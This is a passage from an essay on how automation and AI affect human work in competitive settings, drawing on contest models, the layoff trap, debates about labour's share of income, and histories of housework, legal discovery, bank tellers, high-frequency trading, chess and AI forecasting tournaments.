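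Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that more AI assistance can lower productivity when the AI is unreliable or when assistance affects how people develop their skills. Saving on people can therefore backfire, and a contestant that relies on AI now may later have fewer people able to check it. The kind of tool also matters. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) assume in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* that tools for thinking replace skill at carrying out a task, and that only some of them make good judgement more valuable.

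A human judge can limit the value of using AI to write more. If a court reads only the first ten pages, each side spends its money on improving those pages instead of adding others. This favours human experts if they choose better arguments than AI does. If AI chooses equally well, the page limit still saves money but doesn't protect the experts' jobs.

Faster contests leave less room for human work. A lawyer who has weeks to answer a motion can spare an afternoon to review an AI draft. When machines play in thousandths of a second, a contestant who waits for human advice loses, however good the advice is. People can work only before and after play, by choosing the strategy and studying the results.

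### When routine work is enough to win

Qiu and colleagues distinguish creative effort from mechanistic, or routine, effort. In their model, a contestant's expected score is the sum of what each produces, so enough mechanistic effort can make up for any lack of creative effort.

Contestants spend each hour on whatever raises their score most. When AI is weak, everyone does at least some creative work, and more able people can reach a high score with less effort. When AI passes an upper threshold, even the most able contestant gains more from another hour with the tools than from a first hour of creative work, so nobody does any creative work. Scores then no longer indicate ability, because any given score takes everyone the same effort. Between this threshold and a lower one, the weaker contestants can't be told apart, but the more able ones still stand out.

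The upper threshold rises with the ability of the most able people. If AI helps people learn, the threshold rises as AI improves, but if people let their skills decline, it falls. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence for both effects and leave the question open.

Their Kaggle scripts suggest how much creative work added to scores before ChatGPT. A language model sorted the techniques into mechanistic and creative, labelling as mechanistic anything a data scientist would try by default. The average script contained 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Among non-experts, each extra creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.05 points for each extra mechanistic one.

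The labels are rough, since a stronger language model agreed with only 63% of the first model's "creative" labels. The sample is also narrow. Only about 3% of the entries had public code, and 126 of the scripts came from experts.

In this model, people still supply all the effort, including the effort of running the tools. AI changes the kind of work they do and makes it less dependent on skill. The model cannot predict how many people remain once agents run the tools themselves.

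### The layoff trap

Companies can also compete in ways that remove jobs faster than they themselves would like. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, consider N identical firms that each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales per automated task. That loss falls on all the firms equally, so the firm that lays off the worker bears only ℓ/N of it. Each firm therefore automates a fraction

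(s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would take the whole loss into account and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the over-automation wedge, is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

In one of their examples, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, so s is 0.7 of a wage. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would make more profit if they stopped at 35%. The extra automation hurts workers too. A monopolist would stop at 35%, and the gap grows with the number of competitors. Each firm does best by automating, whatever the others do, so promises of restraint don't hold. A tax of 0.3 of a wage on each automated task would close the gap. A basic income would not,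 because it raises the firms' sales without changing what they gain from automating one more task.

In the baseline model, every task produces one unit of output whether a person or a machine does it. Because firms cannot use AI to make more or better products than their rivals, they compete only on cost, and quality standards cannot rise.

In an extension of their model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let an AI-run task produce more than a human one. A firm that automates faster than its rivals then sells more and takes some of their market share. When all the firms do this, the gains in market share cancel out, and each firm has automated more than in the baseline model. They call this a Red Queen effect. The competition escalates, but it reduces human work instead of adding to it, because firms get ahead by replacing people. They expect less automation if tasks depend on each other, though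 they don't model that case formally.

The trap also requires layoffs to shrink the firms' own market, which is plausible for a large industry whose workers buy its products. This matters much less to two litigants or two trading firms, because paralegals, for example, account for little of the demand for lawsuits. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. Past layoffs have usually caused lasting earnings losses, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

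### Work that people want a person to do

The last kind of work that might remain for people is work that customers value because a person does it. Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that such work probably won't keep labour's share of income from falling to near zero once machines can do everything people can. Wages might still rise, since a small share of a vastly larger income can be worth more than a large share of today's.

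Trammell starts with the case for the opposite view. Suppose a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In one model, machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Human work is limited to, say, one unit per person. When people have five units of machine-made goods each, they spend about half their income on human work. With ten units each, they spend 99%, because an eleventh would be worth almost nothing to them.

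One of Trammell's objections concerns contests. Machines can supply legal work, hacking, marketing and weapons, which buyers value by how much they have relative to their rivals. When everyone's supply doubles, the price falls by about half and spending stays the same, much as in the Tullock contest, so these goods can keep their share of income however abundant they become. The share can even keep growing if the side with more weapons nearly always wins, but it shrinks if extra legal work eventually makes no difference because the evidence decides the case. Turner expected contests to employ the people whom machines had replaced, but in Trammell's account they could use the machines' output instead. Trammell assumes here that nobody needs a person to win.

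Another objection is that listening to a human singer takes an evening, and people give up more by spending it that way as the alternatives improve. New products also compete for people's money. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, although nobody else can make it, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Trammell expects new machine-made products to reduce human-made goods' share of spending in the same way.

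Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more optimistic. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people get richer and spend a larger share of their income on what Imas calls the relational sector, where the person doing the work is part of the product. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts, and already employs nearly 50 million Americans. The precedent is the shift out of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Imas cites research that attributes more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and less than 25% to changes in relative prices.

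Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Bidders apparently felt that an AI print could always have more copies, whatever the experimenters told them. This is direct evidence that some buyers value human origin, though art prints are among the goods where one would most expect that. It is weaker evidence on whether a patient would pay extra for a human diagnosis.

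Imas and Trammell disagree less than it first appears. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that it will remain substantial and that jobs will move to the relational sector. Imas also thinks Trammell is asking about a distant limit. Trammell replied in the comments that the limit is what matters for labour's share, and that Imas's model leaves out new products. People today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and the rich have always spent more on human performers than the poor, yet these performers receive almost none of total spending. So what billionaires buy now is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are that rich.

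The history of performers is a fair objection to Imas's reasoning about the rich, but it is less damaging to the case for care and teaching, which employ far more people. How much human work remains in a contest depends on whether the judge cares who did it. A buyer of handmade prints does, and a voter or an employer might. Who did the work makes no difference to a market price or to whether a lock keeps out an intruder.

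## Earlier automation in housework, law and banking

Earlier technologies also reduced the labor that some kinds of work required, and did so for everyone at about the same time. American housewives, litigators, bankers and investors still spent roughly as much time or money as before, at least for a few decades. The records cover enough time to show what happened after the initial adoption, but they are easy to misread because rivalry is only one of several things that can use up the time a machine saves.

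### Housework

Machines made individual chores much quicker. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a test that the Rural Electrification Authority supervised on American farms in 1945 and 1946. One farm wife, Mrs Verett, needed about eight and a half hours to wash and iron 38 pounds of laundry with her old equipment, which included a gas-powered washing machine. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, she needed under two and a half. The saving over a scrubboard would have been larger.

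Yet American housewives spent slightly more time on laundry in 1964 than in 1925, 6.2 hours a week against 5.8, according to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *Less Work For Mother?* in Invention & Technology. At Mrs Verett's speeds, 5.8 hours is enough to do 26 pounds of laundry the old way, and 6.2 hours is enough to do 97 pounds with electric machines. Families began washing more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt went into the wash, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

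The same thing happened with floors and errands. Families used to carry their rugs outside and beat them twice a year. Once they owned a vacuum cleaner, they cleaned the rugs every week, and many had moved to bigger homes with more carpet. Cars added driving to housewives' work. A time-use researcher quoted by Cowan calculated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours in the 1920s.

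Other people had once done some of this work. American households employed about 91 servants per 1,000 homes in 1910 and 58 in 1920, according to census figures Cowan cites, and new limits on immigration cut the supply further in the 1920s. Electric washers put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. Grocers and bakers stopped delivering, and doctors stopped making house calls. *More Work for Mother* (Cowan, 1985) argues that household machines mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants, which left the housewife doing alone what several people had shared. So while her hours held steady, other people's work, much of it paid, fell substantially.

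Researchers dispute whether housework hours stayed steady. The sociologist Joann Vanek made the best-known case that they did in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), which reported that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as their counterparts had 50 years before. Vanek used published tables of time diaries that the US Department of Agriculture had collected from homemakers between 1924 and 1932. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, compared the original diaries, many of which the National Archives still held, with modern ones. They found that time spent cooking and cleaning had fallen continuously, while more time on childcare and shopping had offset part of the fall. By tracing over 93% of the diarists in the census, they also found that smaller families and paid jobs mostly did not explain the change. Women had changed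 how they did the work, partly because of household machines.

The economist Valerie Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old diary studies to recent surveys to cover the whole population. Women of working age did about six fewer hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men did 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. Vanek was therefore wrong that women's housework had stayed constant, but average housework per person rose slightly over the century, even though chores became easier.

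Many of the hours that women saved went into paid work. Greenwood and colleagues built a model in which families buy appliances as prices fall and wives then choose whether to take a job. In the model, married women's employment rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Appliances alone account for 28 of those points, the narrowing pay gap alone for 10, and the interaction of the two for the rest. But the model cannot be used to test whether standards rose, because Greenwood and colleagues assume that a family with the new machines needs a fixed, smaller number of hours of housework. They also rely on estimates that housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975, a far steeper fall than Ramey found.

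Studies that rely on fewer assumptions give smaller effects. *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (2010) compares American states in the 1960 and 1970 censuses. Because having a job makes a washing machine easier to afford, the study predicts a wife's ownership from how many single women in her state owned one. It attributes about 40% of the decade's rise in wives' employment to appliances. In Britain, *Assessing the Engines of Liberation* attributes 10% to 15% of the rise between 1975 and 1999 to cheaper appliances. Vidart, in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, attributes a quarter of the American rise between 1880 and 1940 to electricity, through the skilled jobs it created outside the home. Cowan thinks most wives took jobs because they needed the money, and that machines and modern medicine only made it bearable to combine a job with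 housework. In 1900, a child's fever might have meant weeks of nursing for the mother.

American women did almost 22 fewer hours of work at home each week in 2023 than in 1900, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*. Their total work fell by only about four hours a week, so little of that time became leisure.

Housework was almost never a contest in the way that lawsuits and trading are, since one family's clean kitchen does not make another's less hygienic. Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, explains the rising standard by what people learned about disease. In Mokyr's model, a family cleans partly for pleasure and partly because it believes that cleaning prevents illness. The strength of that belief is a number, which is 0 if the family suspects no connection between dirt and illness, 1 if it judges the connection correctly,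 and above 1 if it exaggerates the connection and cleans more than its health requires. Discoveries about germs raised the number from the late 19th century, and housework increased with it. Mokyr notes that households do not compete with each other as firms do, although he allows that some people clean for social status, in which case a neighbour's standard could matter.

The best evidence against a ratchet in housework standards is that women could lower them on their own. Cowan reports that housewives with full-time jobs did about 35 hours of housework a week, while those without did 50 to 60. Their homes may have been dustier, but they didn't lose to a rival, whereas a litigant who files a quarter as much as the other side takes a much bigger risk.

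### Discovery in American lawsuits

Discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, takes place between opponents, and one side can run up the other's bill. The party that holds the documents must search them and pay lawyers to check which are relevant and which are confidential, so a request that takes an hour to write can take the opponent months to answer. Curl and colleagues describe two tactics, over-requesting, in which a party demands far more than it needs, and over-producing, in which the party that answers hides a damaging memo among masses of irrelevant documents. In one case they cite, a party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make the other side's lawyers feel sick as they read.

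In legal discovery, each side pays to answer its rival's requests, whereas in the simple contest model each contestant pays only for its own work. As an invented example, suppose two companies can each send a request that costs $1,000 to write and $100,000 to answer. If both send one, each spends $101,000 and neither gains any leverage. If only one does, it spends $1,000 and the other still spends $100,000. If software then halves the cost of checking a document, each side can request twice as many documents, and the cost of answering stays the same.

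Computers could have cut the cost of discovery, because a keyword search is faster than leafing through boxes, but email and shared drives also created vastly more to search. Federal rules require requests to be proportional to what the case needs, and Curl and colleagues point out that judges may allow broader requests as each document gets cheaper to produce.

The cost figures are consistent with this account, though they come from interested parties. Large companies reported average litigation costs of $66 million each in 2000 and $115 million in 2008, counting cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over 1,000 pages in discovery for every page that reached trial. In 2008, the average major case that went to trial involved almost five million pages of documents, of which lawyers marked 4,772 as exhibits.

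The rise from $66 million to $115 million is 74%, or roughly 40% after inflation. It is measured per company, so some of it may come from companies facing more lawsuits or growing larger. Remapping Debate's *Why are taxpayers helping companies pay for all their litigation?* points out that the figures come from a survey that the Searle Center at Northwestern University carried out for three business advocacy groups, which had campaigned for narrower discovery. Only 37 companies supplied the series on costs. In *Wondering about dramatic data on litigation costs in relation to profits*, on the Law Department Management Blog, a specialist in legal budgets doubts another of the survey's results, that companies spent 16 to 24 cents on litigation for each dollar of profit. By the blog's figures, the typical law department spends about 0.2 cents on litigation per dollar of revenue, which is about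 2 cents per dollar of profit for a company with a 10% margin. The respondents were probably companies with unusually large legal bills.

A more neutral source points the same way, though less dramatically. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed lawyers in civil cases that ended in late 2008. Its *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010) reports higher costs in cases where both sides had requested electronic documents, even after controlling for other factors. Costs also rose with the amount at stake, as the contest models predict for a larger prize. But cases in which both sides request electronic documents are probably harder, in ways the controls may miss.

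Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras collected data on 57 large document productions from eight of the biggest American companies for RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012). Review, in which lawyers read the documents to decide what to hand over, took about 73 cents of every dollar spent. The rest went to collecting and processing the files, the steps that computers had done most to speed up. One would expect this pattern when machines improve some steps of a job and the remaining step still needs a person. Here the remaining step was reading, so more documents meant more human hours.

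That protection depended on software being unable to read documents. Software for technology-assisted review learns from a set of documents that lawyers have labelled and then sorts the rest, so people label and check documents instead of reading them all. Pace and Zakaras recommended it as the main way to cut costs. By the early 2010s, large firms had already passed much of their document review to contract lawyers and outside vendors. As a result, *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2016), by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, found that it made up only about 4% of the hours that lawyers at large firms billed. The software would therefore have had little measurable effect on those firms' own lawyers, because the people it threatened worked elsewhere.

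Paralegals, who organise documents and prepare cases under a lawyer's supervision, did better than many forecasters expected. In *Toil and Technology*, the economist James Bessen (2015) notes that their numbers grew strongly from the late 1990s onwards, while electronic discovery software was growing into a billion-dollar business. This shows that software can do part of a job without shrinking the occupation, but we can't tell from it how many paralegals the country would have had if litigants had kept the savings. Curl and colleagues also warn that the evidence on discovery is too limited for firm causal claims about digitisation.

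Debt collection is a better guide to what happens when only one side gets the cheaper method. Technology let collectors buy old debts and file suits in bulk, and American debt collection suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. The people they sued got no comparable help. More than 70% of them lost by default because they never responded, although many of the claims had no merit and a response is fairly simple. These cases did not escalate because one side was absent. The extra work fell on the courts, some of which passed cases to assistants or ran "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence.

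AI could give those defendants a way to answer, which would be good for them but would also mean millions more contested cases. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, predicts that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five, and calls this a rough but conservative estimate. So far the rise within cases is smaller. Shah and Levy counted 23% to 38% more docket entries by mid-2025. Arbel also calculated that moving all of the country's civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, into the $9.4 billion federal court budget would add at most 30% to the courts' capacity. If the forecast is even half right, human judges will be in shorter supply than anyone else in the system, whatever happens to the lawyers.

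### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines took over the bank teller's main task, handing out and taking in money. American banks installed them widely from the 1980s, and Bessen's account of what followed has become the standard example of automation that did not destroy jobs. The average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches with fewer tellers were cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes left about 93% of the original number of tellers (0.65 × 1.43). The remaining tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and accounts.

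Rivalry between banks plausibly explains some of the new branches. A customer usually keeps a main account at one bank, often the most convenient one, so a new branch takes customers from nearby banks as well as serving people better. The standard in this contest was how close a bank had to be to win the account. But states had also long restricted where banks could open branches, and Congress removed most of the remaining barriers between states in 1994. With looser laws and growing suburbs, some of the new branches would have opened even without the cash machine.

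The later decline in teller jobs gets less attention. The number of American bank branches peaked around 2009 and then fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s and about 350,000 in the early 2020s. Cash machines had automated a task inside the branch, but banking by computer and phone removed much of the reason to visit one, and customers began to judge a bank by its app. Banks competed as hard as before, but now on the quality of their software, which required engineers instead of tellers.

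The standard for branches fell back once banks no longer won customers through their branches. Someone who studied tellers in 2005 would have concluded that competition had saved their jobs, which was true at the time.

### The cost of finance as a whole

Banks are one part of an industry that has bought every new information technology, from the telegraph to the data centre. If better technology made finance cheaper, savers and borrowers should by now be paying much less for it. The economist Thomas Philippon (2015) tested this in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, with American data that go back about 130 years. Philippon added up everything the finance industry earns, including both wages and profits, and divided it by the value of the assets it looks after, such as loans, shares and deposits:

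unit cost = income of the finance industry / value of intermediated assets

The cost of moving money from savers to people who borrow or invest stayed between about 1.5% and 2% a year for the whole period. It was about as high after the arrival of the internet as when records were kept in paper ledgers.

This looks like large-scale rent dissipation, though several other things would also keep spending flat. As in the simple Tullock contest, each fund would respond to cheaper computing by buying more analysis to outguess the others, so spending would not fall.

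Philippon's ratio measures what customers pay per dollar of assets, so it can stay level while the price of each transaction falls. The cost of buying 100 shares, for example, has fallen enormously, above all since high-frequency trading began. But a manager who charges 1% of assets earns twice as much when share prices double, without doing any more work.

Higher quality may be another reason the unit cost of finance has not fallen. Lenders now serve young firms and poorer households that banks in 1900 would have turned away, and those loans take more effort to assess. Philippon adjusted for changes in the mix of borrowers and still found no lasting fall in unit cost, but no adjustment can fully capture how much safer or more convenient a service has become.

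Market power is the most damaging alternative explanation because it implies the opposite of a ratchet. If a few firms dominate a market, weak competition lets them keep the savings from better technology as profit or pay, and the cost to customers stays high. Philippon's ratio counts both wages and profits as cost, so it cannot distinguish money firms spend competing from money they keep. In an earlier study of wages, Philippon and Ariell Reshef estimated that 30% to 50% of the gap between pay in finance and pay elsewhere since the mid-1990s was rent, meaning pay above what the workers' skills would earn in another industry.

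Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein (2013), in *The Growth of Finance*, found that finance grew from 4.9% of American GDP in 1980 to 8.3% in 2006, and that asset management and household credit accounted for much of the increase. Fund managers who try to beat the market are in a contest, whereas a bank that makes a mortgage is mostly providing a service, although it competes for the borrower.

The unit cost is measured in dollars, so it does not show how employment changed. Finance's share of American jobs barely changed after 1980 while its share of income rose by more than two-thirds, so the extra money went mainly to higher pay, profits and technology. If a ratchet was at work, it created few jobs. It may have made a limited number of skilled people very expensive, as one would expect when every contestant wants to hire them at once.

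### The missing comparison

Showing that rivalry kept people at work would require comparing the same industry, using the same machines, with and without rivals. None of these records allows that comparison. Households had little to win from each other, so housework comes closest to a case without rivals, and total hours per person held up there anyway. Steady hours after a labour-saving invention are therefore weak evidence that rivalry raised standards, because people also do more of something when it takes less work and they want more of it.

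Comparing countries could help, because they use the same technology under different rules. German judges direct evidence collection, and German parties have no general right to search each other's files. If digitisation raised legal costs much more in the United States than in Germany, over-requesting and over-producing would be a good explanation. Some scholars cited by Curl and colleagues argue that German contracts work about as well as American ones with far fewer words. But the two countries also differ in how lawyers charge, who pays the winner's costs and how often people sue.

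The choice of examples is also biased. Writers on automation keep returning to bank tellers and housewives because the outcome is surprising, and they write less about telephone operators, where it is not. Bessen partly addresses this problem. Of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found that only one, lift operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation. But an occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the census.

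The older machines also all needed a person for some essential step, such as loading the washer, reading the documents or selling the loan. In each case, the extra output created human work only through that step, and tellers lost their jobs when customers no longer needed the counter. An AI agent that completes an assignment from start to finish removes that step. None of these four histories includes a machine that did so while both sides were still competing over the same kind of work.

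## Contests in which machines caught up with people: trading, chess and forecasting

In share trading, chess and forecasting, machines came to do a contestant's whole job while the contest carried on. A rule or an outcome decides who wins in each. An exchange fills whichever order arrives first, checkmate ends a game, and once the votes are counted, anyone can see whose election forecast was closer. This makes it fairly easy to tell when machines caught up with people. It also means that human work gets no extra credit unless someone writes a rule to protect it, as chess organisers did.

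### Trading at machine speed

For most of the 20th century, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had a specialist, a dealer on the trading floor who quoted a price to buy it and a slightly higher price to sell it. The difference, called the spread, paid for the specialist's work and for the risk that shares the specialist held would fall in value. Quoting is a contest because investors trade with whoever offers the best price. In 2001 American exchanges finished switching from fractions of a dollar to cents, which allowed narrower spreads, and later federal rules favoured markets that filled orders electronically. Software could revise thousands of quotes in the time a specialist took to revise one. In 2008 the New York Stock Exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", firms that do most of their quoting by computer.

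Most of the jobs on the trading floor disappeared too. Several thousand people worked there in the late 1990s, and a few hundred do now. Goldman Sachs's desk for trading American shares in New York had 600 traders in 2000 and two in 2017, when MIT Technology Review reported that 200 computer engineers supported the software that had replaced them. That is roughly one new job for every three lost, and the new jobs needed different skills. By Philippon's measure, finance as a whole got no cheaper in these years. Firms now spend money on faster trading, among other things, instead of on traders.

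Suppose an algorithm offers to sell a share at £10.01. The price of a closely related asset then jumps on another exchange, so the share is now worth £10.05. The firm behind the outdated offer sends a message to cancel it, while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest rival can make four pence a share from news that everyone saw. Economists call this latency arbitrage. If ten equally fast firms race, the one with the outdated offer cancels in time only once in ten races, and it widens its spread to cover its losses in the other nine.

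Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured the brief gaps between two prices that should move together, those of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index, traded in New York. The typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit available from it hardly changed. Firms paid heavily to get faster. In 2010 one company finished a cable between the two cities that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster still.

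The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe the opportunity as roughly constant, because the race does not compete it away. In the model that Budish and colleagues built, firms keep joining the race until their total spending on speed equals the prize, whose size depends on how often and how far prices jump. Cheaper speed therefore leads to faster trading but no savings, similar to the effect of cheaper quality in the Tullock contest.

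Ordinary exchange data can't show these races because they record only completed trades, which leaves out the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used messages from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the exchange's largest companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets.

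They also estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The races add about 0.5 basis points to the cost of a trade, or £50 on £1 million of shares. Trading costs have fallen by much more than this since the specialists left, so investors have gained from automation overall, although the races reduce that gain.

A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, which is long enough for 20,000 of these races to run one after another. People can therefore only write the code and build the network beforehand, and switch the system off if it goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it.

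The new jobs pay well, but the race can't fund many of them. If firms spent the entire $5 billion on staff costing $500,000 a year each, they could employ 10,000 people worldwide. In practice, much of the money goes on equipment, such as computers that firms place in the exchange's own data centre.

Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market and propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in, for example, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival would gain only if news arrived so close to the end of an interval that the faster firm could meet the deadline and the slower one could not. About one piece of news in 10,000 would arrive in that window. Otherwise, everyone would have time to respond, and if several firms wanted the share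 on offer at £10.01, they would have to outbid each other, raising the price to about £10.05. In a letter to the American futures regulator, they added that batching would make markets deeper and less prone to very brief crashes.

Exchanges have had little reason to switch to batch auctions, because they sell the fast connections that the race makes valuable. Taiwan's stock exchange moved from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Batch auctions would limit spending on speed, as page limits do for spending on court filings, but they would not bring the specialists back, because software would still quote better prices than a person on the floor.

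### Chess with and without engines

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov responded by promoting "advanced chess", in which both players may consult an engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. In 1998 he tried it against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With engines on both sides the match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

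A 2005 freestyle chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Entrants included Hydra, a chess supercomputer, and grandmasters assisted by chess engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They had learned which program to trust in which kind of position, and they compared the programs' suggestions before choosing a move. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines mattered more than strong players or strong hardware. People often cited the result to argue that people and AI working together would continue to do better than either alone.

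Teams of people and engines kept some of their edge into the early 2010s, so the partnership that won in 2005 lasted roughly ten years. By the end of the 2010s there was little sign that a person still added anything, because engines made fewer of the mistakes that people used to catch. The exact results of chess games helped the engines improve. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, which works only if the rules settle the result of each game. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

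Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the game's international federation allows them to use engines. Almost all games in top events now end in draws, and in recent world championship finals only a few of well over 100 games have had a winner. In the Tullock contest, slightly higher quality always improves the odds slightly, but chess seems to have a ceiling, since most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Once both players are close enough to that ceiling, another week of analysis by a person or a computer doesn't change the result. The standard stays high, but there is hardly any reward for exceeding it. Organisers of engine championships reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced positions and having each engine play both sides.

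The rules of in-person chess ban engines during the game. A phone can now beat the world champion, so organisers search players and scan for devices. The ban has kept people in the contest because spectators and sponsors want to watch people play. Investors have no such preference for human traders, so a similar ban in trading would have far less support.

Engines still changed the players' work. Before a game, a player and hired assistants use them to search for surprising opening moves and work out the replies, and the player then memorises the results. The opponent does the same, so each needs more preparation to get the same chance of an advantage. Players may not bring the analysis into the playing hall, so it is useful only to the extent that they can remember it. This rising standard of preparation creates human work, although only for a small number of professionals and their assistants.

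In 2018 Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 regular games of their world championship match and settled the title with faster ones. Top players drew many games long before home computers could help them, although people often blame engines for results like this. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov drew 40 of 48 games in their unfinished match of 1984–85. Carlsen has since promoted a version of chess that shuffles the starting position of the pieces. With 960 possible starts, memorising openings is pointless, so both players can save that effort without either falling behind.

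### Forecasting

Forecasters compete to give the most accurate probabilities for future events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a seasonal Cup open to people and AI systems. An AI came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to de Neufville, who works with the company that built it (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. This was the first time an AI had won, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

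The Cup is an imperfect test of skill because it favours contestants who answer many questions. In spring, one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd against 1,130 people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it also placed 33rd among the 54 contestants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, slightly below the middle. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

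A separate Metaculus series gives a cleaner comparison. Ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The organisers hide the professionals' answers so the bots can't copy them. They combine the ten professionals into one team and ten of the best bots into another. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

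| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the bots and the professionals shrank from 20 points to 0.26 in about a year, after four seasons in which the bots had shown no clear improvement. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the 0.26-point difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still have a slight edge. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

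The bots also compete with each other, and in those contests the standard has clearly risen. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give a general-purpose model a news summary and broadly the same prompt each season. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second in the next. In spring 2026 these bots used newer models, but none reached the top ten, Metaculus reports. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. The number of bots grew from 173 in spring to 274 in summer. The spring prize pool was $50,000 for 111 outside bots, or about $450 each, so most of their makers were probably competing for practice or reputation.

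Another comparison uses *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. They score 68.9 on the ForecastBench index and the best specialised AI scores 68.8, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). A score of 100 means perfect foresight, and giving every event a 50% chance scores 50. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty, and they admit that the adjustment "grows less reliable over time".

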